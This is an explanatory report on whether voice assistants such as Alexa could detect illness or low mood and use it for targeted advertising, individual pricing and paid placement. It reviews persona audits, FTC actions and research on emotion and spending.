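Psychologists disagree about how closely expressions match feelings. Some, in a tradition associated with Paul Ekman, hold that basic emotions such as anger and fear have characteristic expressions that people share across cultures. Emotions can alter breathing and muscle tension, which alter the voice, so on this view a good classifier could infer the feeling from the sound. Critics, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, argue that people express the same emotion in many ways and that one expression can accompany many emotions. For example, an angry person may go quiet, and someone in the kitchen may raise her voice only to be heard over the extractor fan.

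Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that people also judge moods usefully from imperfect cues. Software could use context too, such as the speaker's words and the noise in the room. This is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the original claim, since the voice is then only one clue among several.

A loud, fast voice is fairly good evidence of *arousal*, which means how worked up someone is. It is weaker evidence of *valence*, which means how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, because delight and fury can both make people loud. An assistant might therefore detect that a user is worked up without being able to tell whether she is happy or angry. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) found that arousal in speech mattered more than valence for detecting depression.

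### Differences between speakers

Error rates differ between groups. In the study by Mazur and colleagues, sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men, while specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. The program would therefore miss a larger share of depressed men and wrongly flag a larger share of women who were not depressed. It also missed more cases among people aged 60 or over. Other systems can disadvantage different groups. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) found that even strong systems performed unevenly, for example with better results for young and middle-aged men.

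Depression detectors have transferred reasonably well between some European languages, according to *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*. But the effect of a language is difficult to separate from the effect of how researchers collected the recordings. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) examines five collections with different rates of depression, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising which collection a recording came from. Because English and Italian each had only one collection, recognising either language would also identify the collection.

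There is less evidence about accents. Mazur and colleagues recruited English speakers from across the United States and Canada and reported results by race and ethnicity. Sensitivity ranged from 67.4% for Asian or Pacific Islander participants to 80.3% for Hispanic or Latine participants. Those categories are only a rough guide to how people speak, and the estimates for smaller groups are less certain. A home assistant might classify an accent that was rare in its training data as an abnormality, especially in a visitor for whom it has no personal baseline.

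### When a wrong guess is still profitable

Suppose that 3% of the people speaking to an assistant have a cold, and that its classifier has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, roughly in line with the best 2017 score. Among 1,000 speakers, 30 have a cold, and the classifier flags 21 of them. It also flags 30% of the 970 people who are well, or 291 people. Only 21 of the 312 flagged people, about 7%, have a cold.

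Waiting for a second flag would raise the figure to about 14% if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because someone with a naturally rough voice may set off the classifier every day.

A 7% success rate would make a terrible diagnosis, but it may be good enough for an advertisement. Let *p* now be the chance that the listener is ill, *r* the share of ill listeners who buy when they hear the offer, *m* the profit margin on a sale, and *c* the cost of the advertising slot. If well people never buy, an offer pays when:

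*p* × *r* × *m* > *c*

With *r* = 5%, *m* = $2 and *c* = $0.005, an offer is profitable when *p* is above 5%, and the flagged group is just above that. A thousand offers would cost $5 and bring in about $6.73 if sent to flagged people, but $3 if sent to people chosen at random. The classifier turns a loss into a profit even though 93% of the people it flags are well. At these prices, a sensitivity and specificity of 63% would be enough to break even.

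The seller may do even better in practice, because some well people buy cough drops too. If one in a thousand did so after hearing the offer, the break-even value of *p* would fall to about 3%, and the seller would barely need a classifier. But the formula leaves out annoyance and any legal liability for wrong inferences. If each mistaken offer cost the seller more than about a fifth of a cent in lost goodwill, the profit in the original example would disappear. When an outside brand buys the slot, though, much of that cost may fall on the company that makes the assistant.

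Coppock and colleagues give a more general formula for the average value of a health test, which takes all four possible outcomes into account:

*EU* = π[(*u*₁₁ − *u*₀₁) × sensitivity + *u*₀₁] + (1 − π)[(*u*₀₀ − *u*₁₀) × specificity + *u*₁₀]

Here π is the share of people who are ill, and each *u* is the value of one outcome. The first subscript is the test result and the second is whether the person is actually ill, so *u*₁₀ is the value of a false alarm and *u*₀₁ is the value of a missed case. For the cough-drop seller, a correct flag is worth *rm* − *c*, a false alarm is worth −*c*, and the other two outcomes are worth nothing, so the formula gives a positive result exactly when *p* × *r* × *m* > *c*.

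A false health warning might worry a well person or send her to a doctor, and a missed case might delay treatment. If 3% of speakers had a cold and a classifier had a sensitivity of 70%, it would need a specificity of about 98% for even half of its cold warnings to be right.

Doctors can compare tests using the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is a test's sensitivity divided by the share of well people it flags. Ravi and Noufi cite a ratio above 5 as the conventional standard for a decisive positive result. Their eleven classifiers had ratios from 1.24 to 1.98. The seller in this example needs a ratio of about 1.7.

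## What is known about assistants' present use of household data for advertising

Amazon says that what people ask Alexa can affect the advertisements they get. Its example is someone who asks for recipe ideas and then sees or hears advertisements for cooking utensils. Independent researchers have confirmed that requests to an Echo affect advertising, mainly by creating fictitious users and tracking the advertising they get. They have tested the effect of what people ask for much more thoroughly than the effect of how people sound.

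### How a persona audit works

Researchers outside Amazon cannot inspect its servers, so some use persona audits. They create artificial users who are as alike as possible, give each a different history, and compare the advertisements or labels that each receives. If the users differ only in their histories, the histories are the most likely cause of any difference in the results.

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known audit of how a home assistant uses household data for advertising. An earlier version, *Your Echos are Heard* (2022), cited Amazon's illness patent as one reason such audits are needed.

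The researchers opened ten Amazon accounts and gave each its own Echo, browser profile and internet address. Nine accounts were interest personas, such as Fashion & Style, Pets & Animals and Health & Fitness. For each persona, they installed the 50 most-reviewed *skills* (Alexa apps, usually made by outside companies) in its category, and a computer read each skill's sample commands aloud to the Echo in a synthetic voice. The tenth account, the control, had no skills installed, and its Echo received no spoken commands.

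Each persona had its own automated browser, which was logged in to the persona's Amazon account and visited 200 popular websites. All the sites used *header bidding*, a type of advertising auction in which the visitor's browser receives the bids, so the researchers could read them. The ten browsers visited the same sites at the same time, and the researchers compared only advertising slots that loaded for every persona. They also discarded any changes the websites made to the browser profiles, so that these visits would not add to the personas' browsing histories.

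The browsers made six rounds of visits after the skills were installed and 25 more after the commands were spoken, between December 2021 and early February 2022. The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account, including its list of advertising interests.

Advertisers usually bid more to reach people they know something about, so bids are useful evidence of data use. The content of an advertisement can mislead, because anyone might see a car advertisement.

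Iqbal and colleagues studied advertisements on websites because Amazon allowed audio advertisements only in streaming skills and usually required a large minimum budget. Their results can therefore show that speaking to an Echo affects which advertisements a person later sees on a laptop, but they don't cover what Alexa recommends aloud.

### What the Echo audit found

Amazon listed advertising interests for three of the nine interest personas. It listed fashion, beauty products and video entertainment for the Fashion & Style persona, and electronics and home goods for the Smart Home persona. For the Health & Fitness persona, it listed electronics and do-it-yourself tools after the skills were installed and only the tools after the commands were given, with no health-related interests at either stage.

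Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but speaking to them did. The table gives the bids per thousand impressions after the spoken commands. The last column gives the *p*-value, adjusted for the researchers' nine comparisons. They counted a difference as statistically significant if its adjusted *p*-value was below 0.05.

| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
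| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Connected Car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| Pets & Animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Religion & Spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Fashion & Style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart Home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| Wine & Beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Health & Fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |

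In the study, six personas received significantly higher bids than the control. The Health & Fitness persona was not one of them, although it received a bid 30 times the control's mean. A few advertisers bid heavily for this persona, but its typical bid was the lowest of any interest persona. Even the highest bid was only about 4.6 per thousand impressions, or less than half a cent per advertisement shown if the bids were in dollars.

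There was only one account per persona, so something unusual about the control account could have distorted all nine comparisons. The earlier bids make this less likely. The control had a higher mean bid than seven of the nine interest personas in the last three rounds before the commands, but a lower one than eight of them in the first three rounds afterwards. Bids fell for most accounts over this period, probably because Christmas had passed, but they rose for Health & Fitness, from 0.564 to 0.826. The study neither established nor ruled out that advertisers paid more for that persona.

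The researchers collected 20,210 advertisements after the commands and manually examined the 255 from Amazon and the 79 from companies whose skills they had installed. Only the Health & Fitness persona received Amazon's advertisements for a dehumidifier (seven times) and essential oils (once). These matched two of its skills, one about air quality and one about the benefits of essential oils.

The match is suggestive, but advertisements can also go to only one persona for no apparent reason. For example, only the Religion & Spirituality persona received advertisements for Amazon's Kindle, 14 in all. None of the skill makers' advertisements went only to the persona that had used their skills.

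Amazon itself was probably responsible for most of the targeting. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon's servers, and only 31 contacted those of a company other than Amazon or the skill's maker. Some personas received high bids even though their skills contacted no such company.

Information may have spread further through *cookie syncing*, in which two companies match the identifiers they use for the same browser. In the study, 41 companies synced with Amazon, and those companies synced with 247 others. Syncing lets companies combine what they know about a person, but evidence of syncing does not show what information they exchanged.

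### What the audit says about voices

Iqbal and colleagues tested interaction metadata, the record of which skills someone installs and uses, but not tone of voice. They state that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings for targeted advertising, based on Amazon's own 2018 statement to Maheshwari rather than on their experiment.

When the earlier version of the research came out, Amazon called some of its conclusions "inaccurate inferences or speculation", according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. Amazon accepted, however, that a record of what someone buys or plays through Alexa may inform advertising. Iqbal and colleagues had found no clear statement of this in Amazon's policies during their research, and they report that Amazon added one after learning of their results.

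### Profiles from talking to the assistant itself

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri build profiles from requests made directly to them rather than through skills. Over 20 months, the researchers ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries. They counted each action on an account as an experiment, including checking a new account for labels, so there were fewer than 1,171 invented users.

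In their largest round of tests, in summer 2024, the researchers usually created ten new accounts for each persona. They played the assistant questions recorded in one researcher's voice, then waited up to four weeks for labels to appear. They read Google's labels on its advertising settings page and asked Amazon and Apple for copies of the data those companies held.

Google gave people demographic labels, sometimes before they had said anything. It labelled 195 of 200 unused accounts as homeowners and 194 as having moderately high incomes. Asking questions that a renter might ask corrected the homeowner label in 80% of the renter accounts. Questions about relationships produced the right label in 70% of the accounts for married people and 10% of those for people in a relationship. Questions about income and parenthood never produced the right label.

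Google assigned the correct label more often, and sooner, after typed web searches than after spoken questions. Across the seven labels that Google assigned correctly after at least one method, the average success rate was 63% for web searches and 34% for spoken questions. Labels took an average of 2.2 days to appear after web searches and 18 days after speech.

General questions to Alexa about fashion, pets or electronics added no advertising labels to a profile, but commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the expected label every time, after an average of 7.7 days.

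None of the seven Alexa personas concerned health. If the same pattern held for medicines, a father who asked how long a fever lasts would get no label, but the coughing woman would get one after agreeing to buy cough drops.

The Alexa result is hard to reconcile with Amazon's example of recipe ideas, because asking for a recipe is not a shopping command. The policy may allow uses that Amazon was not making in 2024, or that its labels do not show. Iqbal and colleagues had also found that Amazon inferred interests from skill use without any purchase.

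For Siri, the researchers found no labels, although Apple's privacy policy allowed the company to infer interests for advertising. They also linked Google accounts to the iPhone to check whether Google was building profiles from searches that Siri passed on, and found no sign that it was. This is good evidence that Apple was not creating visible profiles from the questions they asked, but it does not rule out other uses of Siri data.

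The opt-outs worked as far as the researchers could tell. Google cleared the labels, and they had not returned four weeks after the researchers switched personalisation back on. Amazon's recommendations became generic. Google also let users correct a single label, while Amazon only let them opt out.

### What companies now say they do

These audits came before Alexa+ reached the public. Amazon's current description of Alexa covers both the original Alexa and Alexa+, and says the assistant may tailor recommendations to topics people have discussed with it. Amazon's explanation of advertising on Alexa does not exclude health or any other topic.

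Amazon may also pass relevant information from Alexa+ conversations to the developers of skills. In Amazon's example, someone asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa gives the skill information from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches. This is meant to improve the playlist, but it also lets an outside company receive information from conversations that did not involve its skill. Developers do not receive the voice recordings.

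Alexa's advertising opt-out does not apply to Amazon's advertisements in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when someone uses those services through Alexa. On an Echo with a screen, people can turn off targeting but not the advertisements, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*. The advertisements carry the word "Sponsored", but other suggestions, including Amazon's own recommendations, do not.

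Amazon's personalised advertisements can also appear on other companies' websites, according to *Interest-Based Ads* (2025), its notice for UK customers. Iqbal and colleagues looked for them on such sites. Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Dot* notes that Amazon says it does not use personally identifying information to display these advertisements. That would still allow the use of a status tag, because a seller of cough drops does not need to know the customer's name.

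Advertising may become part of conversations with assistants. Straight Arrow News' *Amazon's CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations* reports that Andy Jassy said there will be opportunities, as people have longer conversations with Alexa+, for advertising to help them discover products and to "drive revenue". He was describing a plan, and his remark is not evidence that Amazon would use signs of illness in its advertising.

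Amazon has also made it harder to keep recordings off its servers. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon* (Reid, 2025) reports that Alexa devices have sent all their recordings to the cloud since 28 March 2025. Previously, some owners could have their commands processed on the device. Recording still starts with the wake word. WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, which draws on an interview with Iqbal, says that technology companies have typically used data from voice commands to personalise advertising. The change gives Amazon more audio that it could analyse, but it is not evidence that Amazon analyses the audio for signs of a cold.

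Meta has said more than Amazon about how it uses conversations. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's spoken and typed conversations with its AI to choose posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking might get advertisements for boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion or several other sensitive subjects to show advertisements. However, it might not treat a request for chicken soup and a humidifier as a conversation about health, even though the request suggests that someone has a cold.

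Researchers have begun to audit generative assistants too. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria et al., 2025) tested ten AI assistants that people add to their web browsers. Several assistants inferred users' characteristics, such as age, income and interests, and used them to personalise later answers. Some also collected what people typed into forms, including on pages with health information. Because the study concerned personalised answers, it is evidence that generative assistants build profiles of users, but not that they use them to sell advertising.

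Some televisions identify what is on the screen, which helps advertisers target viewers. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi and colleagues, 2024) found that Samsung and LG sets did this even when people used them as a display for another device, and that they stopped when the researchers opted out.

### The belief that devices secretly listen

Many people have mentioned a product aloud and then seen an advertisement for it. This can happen even if no microphone picked up the conversation. The person, or a friend on the same home network, may have searched for the product earlier. People also see many advertisements and tend to remember the few that match a recent conversation.

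Experiments on phones have not supported the belief that they secretly listen to conversations to target advertising. *Panoptispy* (Pan et al., 2018) examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found no evidence that any secretly sent out microphone audio. It did find apps that recorded the screen and sent the video to other companies. In 2019 the security company Wandera played pet-food advertisements to phones for half an hour a day over three days and kept identical phones in a silent room. No pet-food advertisements appeared on the phones, and data use did not differ notably between the two groups.

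These tests make constant, widespread eavesdropping unlikely, because sending hours of audio would use data and battery power. They are weaker evidence against an app that listens rarely, or one that turns speech into a few keywords on the phone and sends only those.

The belief that devices listen to conversations to target advertising seemed to gain support in 2023, when Cox Media Group began offering small businesses a service called "Active Listening". The company said the service used AI to find customers from conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers. It wrote on its website, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Its staff named Alexa and Google among 570 sources of data.

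The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, concluded that the service did not listen to anyone. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox used no voice data and resold lists of e-mail addresses from data brokers at a large markup. Cox had promised each business nearby customers, but the lists covered people across the country. Willison (2026) recalls guessing in 2024 that "active listening" was an impressive name for ordinary advertising methods.

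Cox and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay $930,000, including $880,000 from Cox. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reported in August that the settlement was final. The money is for the businesses that bought the service, since they were the ones misled. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's voice data without adequate consent would have broken the law, and that accepting an app's compulsory terms did not amount to opting in.

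According to the FTC, whose account no court tested, one well-publicised claim of covert listening was false. The case does not rule out covert listening by other companies. It does show that some businesses were willing to pay for advertising based on private conversations, and that a seller could pass off a list of e-mail addresses as data from such conversations.

Two large settlements concern accidental recording. In one, made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri. The plaintiffs said Siri had switched on without being asked and recorded private conversations. Two said they then received advertisements for products they had mentioned, and another said he received one for a surgical treatment after discussing it with his doctor. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

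Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant, and also denied wrongdoing. Companies may settle to avoid an expensive or embarrassing trial, so the payments are not proof that either company used private conversations for advertising. Assistants sometimes record by mistake, but that is different from constant surveillance, and neither settlement shows what happened to the recordings.

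### What outside audits cannot see

Iqbal and colleagues used a synthetic voice, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same voice throughout so that differences between speakers would not affect the results. These choices made the experiments more reliable, but they also left no sore throats for a system to detect. Neither study tested coughs on an Echo.

Researchers could test the patent's idea by playing identical requests to two groups of new accounts, with a cough added to the recordings for one group. They would need many accounts, because advertisements vary widely by chance. They would also have to record what the assistant said, since it might offer cough drops aloud without changing any web advertisements. If only the accounts in the cough group received such offers, that would be strong evidence that the cough had caused them.

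If a recorded cough led to no related advertising, Amazon might not analyse coughs, might not have recognised that one, or might not have had a seller who wanted to advertise that day. It might also use coughs only in some countries or on some devices. Companies also change these systems constantly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same method in spring 2023 and summer 2024, and found that Google's labels had become slower and less accurate.

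Researchers can see which servers an Echo contacts, but encryption hides the contents of the messages, and researchers can't follow the data once it reaches Amazon. A company's response to a request for personal data may leave out some of the labels it has inferred, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

A status tag might be deleted before it can be disclosed. An assistant could use a "sore throat" tag to choose what it says next, then delete the tag seconds later. If the woman requested a copy of her data the following week, it would show her order for cough drops but not why Alexa had offered them.

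## Why an offer timed to illness or low mood is worth more to a seller

Cough drops are worth much more to someone whose throat hurts than to someone who feels well. A seller who knows whose throat hurts can stop paying to reach everyone else, and part of its gain comes from serving those customers well. But people who are ill or low may also shop less carefully, and the seller earns more if they compare fewer prices, choose a more expensive version or agree to an extra they would normally refuse.

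### Need and reduced judgement

In the earlier formula for when an offer is profitable, detecting illness raises *p*, the chance that the listener is ill. Good timing can also raise *r*, the share of ill listeners who buy, and *m*, the profit on a sale.

If the offer comes just as the woman's throat starts to hurt, *r* might rise from 5% to 10%. If she is too tired to compare prices and accepts a packet that earns the seller $4 instead of $2, *m* doubles. Either change doubles what the seller can afford to bid, so in an auction, finding someone who won't check the price is worth as much to the seller as finding someone who needs cough drops.

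When a woman has a sore throat at night, fast delivery is more useful to her, and she is also less inclined to look elsewhere. Cough drops are worth more to her while she is ill, so her willingness to pay more for them is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. It is fairer to compare her choice with the one she would make if she were just as ill but had time to compare prices and read about the products.

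### Three versions of the order

Suppose the packet sells for $5 with free delivery tomorrow and costs the seller $3 to supply. After careful thought, the woman would pay up to $7 for it.

The figures in this example are invented. One-hour delivery raises the price to $9. The courier adds $2.50 to the seller's costs, but relief tonight is worth another $5 to the customer. Alexa then suggests adding an $8 zinc supplement that costs the seller $3 to supply. The customer agrees, although she would have paid no more than $2 if she'd had time to read about it.

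| Order | She pays | Worth to her | Her gain | Seller's cost | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough drops tomorrow | $5 | $7 | $2 | $3 | $2 |
| Cough drops within the hour | $9 | $12 | $3 | $5.50 | $3.50 |
| Within the hour, plus supplement | $17 | $14 | −$3 | $8.50 | $8.50 |

The seller's revenue is $12 higher on the last order than on the first. Of that, $4 is for faster delivery, which is worth $5 to the woman, and $8 is for the supplement, which is worth only $2 to her. Half of the extra revenue therefore pays for something she values, and the other half comes from her not having thought the purchase over.

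Adding the supplement to an order of cough drops more than quadruples the seller's profit on that order. If just as many people accepted the larger order, the seller could bid more than four times as much for the slot and outbid a rival that sold only cough drops. The seller could not tell from its sales records which customers had wanted the supplement and which had been too tired to refuse.

### Sadness and spending

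Most of the experimental evidence that a temporary state changes what people will pay concerns sadness. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart strings and purse strings*, showed students film clips and then asked them to choose between a set of highlighter pens and various sums of cash. Students who had watched a sad scene from *The Champ* gave up about 30% more cash for the pens than those who had watched a nature documentary.

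Disgust, which the researchers induced with a clip from *Trainspotting*, instead lowered the value that students put on the pens. An assistant that detected only that a user felt bad therefore could not predict whether she would pay more or less than usual.

In a later experiment, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008), in *Misery is not Miserly*, gave 33 people $10 each and let them spend it on an insulated water bottle. Participants said whether they would buy it at each price from nothing to $10, in steps of 50 cents. They knew the researchers would pick one price at random and hold them to their answer, so they had no reason to understate what the bottle was worth to them. Sad participants would pay $2.11 on average, compared with $0.56 for those in a neutral mood.

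The study had so few participants that it gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The effect also appeared only in participants who were focused on themselves, which the researchers measured by counting words such as "I" and "me" in essays written after the film. Cryder and colleagues suggest that sadness lowers people's sense of self-worth and that a new possession seems to restore it, though they accept that other explanations could fit.

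*The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) reported a smaller effect in a replication with 111 students, which used different films and again offered a water bottle or cash. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and the others at $5.35, a difference of 20%, or 0.40 standard deviations, that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Offering students popcorn during the film, to see whether a treat would relieve the urge to acquire something, made no detectable difference.

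Pooling this result with the 2004 experiment gave an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. A more cautious pooling method gave a result just short of statistical significance. Lerner was an author of all three papers. Garg and colleagues call for larger replications, ideally across several laboratories.

Mood had no significant effect on what people were willing to pay in a different kind of task. In *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change*, Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) made 298 people in New Zealand feel happy, sad or neutral, then asked which beaches they would travel to for cleaner water or more fish. The result confirmed that of a 2016 study with the same design.

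These choices were hypothetical, so the result does not contradict the experiments with pens and bottles. The sad films may also have done little to lower people's mood. Viewers reported feeling less happy, but software that analysed their faces did not detect the change.

Sadness probably makes people pay somewhat more for small goods, at least straight after a sad film. None of these experiments tested people with colds, so they are not evidence that a cold weakens judgement. The value of detecting sadness also depends on accuracy. If sad people would pay 20% more than people in a neutral mood, but only a fifth of the people an assistant labelled sad were sad, the labelled group would pay only 4% more on average. A seller that charged the whole group 20% more would overcharge most of them and lose sales.

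Buying something may also help a person who feels low. In their review *Emotion-linked shopping in digital media environments*, Jiang and Zhao (2026) warn against assuming this just because people shop when upset. To show that shopping helped, researchers would have to measure the emotion just before and just after it. The review found the clearest experimental evidence for a narrower claim, that making choices can temporarily restore a sense of control. If the benefit comes from making choices, an assistant that names one product and asks the user to approve it provides little of that benefit.

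### Selling to people at their lowest

In 2013 the media agency PHD surveyed American women about when they felt least attractive, in order to find the best timing for messages about beauty products (PHD, *New Beauty Study Reveals Days, Times And Occasions When U.S. Women Feel Least Attractive*, 2013). Monday was the worst day for 46% of the women (MediaPost, *Study: For Women Monday Is The Ugliest Day Of The Week*). 67% felt unattractive when sick and 60% when crying, according to a radio station's summary (Lite Rock 96.9, *Study pinpoints days times women feel least attractive*).

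Time's *'Predatory' Reason Marketers Target Women on Mondays* reported that PHD advised marketers to concentrate their messages "during prime vulnerability moments". But much of what PHD proposed for those moments was encouraging, such as beauty tips and help getting organised for the week. Its head of brand planning also told marketers that they needed to know the wrong time to approach women. The survey asked women how they felt, so it does not show that they bought more lipstick on Mondays.

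Four years later, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which two Facebook executives in Australia described what the company could learn about the moods of young users, some only 14. According to the newspaper, the executives wrote that Facebook could work out when these users felt "insecure" or "worthless" and needed "a confidence boost". Facebook called the article misleading and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

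If Facebook's account is right, no advertiser could have picked out one insecure teenager. Advertisers could still have used aggregated data to choose which days or hours to advertise, much as they could use PHD's survey. The leak is evidence that Facebook employees thought such information would interest advertisers, but not that anyone sold more by using it.

Call centres already act on emotions inferred from voices, according to Joseph Turow, a communications professor who interviewed people in the industry. He told Akst in an interview for the *Pennsylvania Gazette* that software may judge how angry or worried a caller sounds while checking how valuable a customer the caller is. It might then tell the agent to offer a discount, or route the call to someone who is good at *upselling*, which means persuading a buyer to spend more on a better product or an extra one. The same inference can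 therefore lead a caller to spend either less or more. In an article for The Conversation, Turow wrote that software can also send talkative callers to agents who are skilled at selling more expensive goods to talkative people.

### Matching the pitch to the person

The best-known field experiments on psychological targeting tested personality, which changes much more slowly than mood. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published the results of three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred personality traits such as extraversion from people's Facebook likes and wrote advertisements to suit each personality type. People who saw an advertisement that matched their personality clicked up to 40% more often and bought up to 50% more often than people who saw a mismatched one.

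Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Within each audience, its software selected who saw an advertisement, favouring people with a higher predicted chance of responding. The extraverts who saw one advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw another, so some of the difference in sales may have come from the people rather than the wording. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results.

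Matching may still work, but the criticism means the reported size of the effect is unreliable. Even accurate figures would not show that a seller gains by approaching someone at a weak moment, because the researchers did not vary their advertisements with people's passing moods.

### Digital market manipulation

In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that companies would soon be able to find and exploit each customer's weak moments. He built on the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who used "market manipulation" to describe how firms profit from common errors of judgement, such as treating $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. A shop shows everyone the same $9.99, but Calo was concerned about companies that deal with customers through devices, because they can record what each customer does, tailor the offer and choose when to make it.

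Calo describes how a company could model how a customer normally behaves, then search millions of transactions for times when people departed from that pattern in ways that made it money. The company would note the circumstances and wait for them to recur, without needing to know why they had that effect. In his invented example, people might pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut. A home assistant could similarly learn that a household rejects supplements at noon but accepts them late at night when someone is coughing.

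Calo also describes "disclosure ratcheting", in which a company uses what it knows about a person to get her to reveal more. A sponsored question about the woman's sore throat would do this. Another technique is to tailor the pitch to the customer, so that someone who follows the crowd hears that a toothpaste is a best seller, while someone who fears missing out hears that supplies are limited.

Good salespeople have always read their customers, but Calo argues that they could do this for only a few people at a time, while advertising reached millions and treated them much alike. Software can read individual customers and reach millions of them. It can also approach people who had not decided to shop. The FTC recognised this problem in 1972, when it gave customers of door-to-door sellers a period in which to cancel.

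Calo would have regulators act against personalisation only where the interests of the company and the customer clearly diverge, as when a florist charges a woman more because it knows she has just quarrelled with her spouse. By this test, one-hour delivery of cough drops at a standard fee looks harmless, but a supplement that sells mainly to exhausted people does not.

The account's main weakness is a lack of evidence that companies can find such moments reliably and do exploit them. Calo admits that he "speculates to a degree" and offers what he calls early signs, including a patent application from Pitney Bowes on advertising informed by behavioural economics and the sale of lists of easily deceived customers. He also mentions that Facebook had hired Eckles, a researcher on tailored persuasion, but doesn't suggest that the company used Eckles's methods. Eckles later criticised the Facebook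 experiments.

The studies of sadness and personality do little to fill this gap. Passing moods are hard to detect, their effects on spending seem modest, and a badly timed offer can permanently annoy a customer. But software that maximises sales could learn to exploit tired or unhappy people without anyone at the company noticing, so the absence of a documented case is only weak reassurance.

### Prices set for one person

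A seller could use the same signals to change the price. Suppose it charged the woman $11 for cough drops delivered within the hour because it had detected her cough, while everyone else paid $9. She would probably still buy, since they are worth $12 to her. But she would pay $2 more for the same thing, and her gain would fall from $3 to $1.

Many economists would say that this kind of pricing just moves money from the customer to the seller and wastes nothing, and that some customers would pay less under it. Calo replies that customers spend time and effort avoiding it, for example by hiding their identity or checking prices in several browsers. To avoid it with a home assistant, a person would have to hide signs of illness, such as coughing, from the device.

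The FTC calls the use of personal data to set individual prices *surveillance pricing*. In January 2025 its staff published initial findings based on documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice. These companies had worked with at least 250 clients and could draw on data such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, software had identified a shopper as a new parent, and the shopper saw more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results.

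The seller in that example can profit without changing the price of any thermometer, by choosing which one the parent sees. An assistant that recommends a single packet of cough drops could do this even more easily. The staff found that such tools exist, but did not establish how often retailers use them to charge people more, and did not report any retailer setting prices based on a customer's cough. Two of the five commissioners objected to releasing early findings shortly before a change of administration.

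New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. The act requires most businesses that set a price by algorithm using a customer's personal data to state, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can cost a business up to $1,000.

The woman would learn from the notice that her data had affected the price, but not that the data was a cough or that others paid $2 less. The law also doesn't seem to cover an assistant that recommends a more expensive packet at the price everyone pays, or adds a supplement to the order. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking retailers, grocers and hotels how they used personal data to set prices, to check whether they were complying with the state's existing privacy law.

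## Paid placement and self-preferencing when the assistant fulfils the need

When the woman in Amazon's patent accepts the offer of cough drops, she lets Alexa choose the brand. Amazon could send her its own brand, or one whose maker has paid for the mention. A *paid placement* is a position in results or answers that a seller has paid for. *Self-preferencing* is when a platform favours its own products or services over rivals' in its rankings or answers. Supermarkets do both when they charge brands for shelf space and put their own label at eye level, but their customers can see the competing products.

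### One spoken answer

On a web page, products further down the list still get some attention. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) modelled the share of shoppers' attention that goes to the product at rank *r* as *p*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1). They set *p* at 0.35, based on an industry estimate that 35% of Amazon's shoppers click on the first product. The first three products then get 35%, 23% and 15% of the attention. When Alexa answers a request with a single product, that product gets all of it.

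A customer can ask for alternatives, but she has to hear them one at a time and remember the prices. When Dash and colleagues tested Alexa, it also put its chosen product in the customer's basket, so she only had to say "order it now". People tend to accept a default, partly because it saves effort and partly because they take it as a recommendation.

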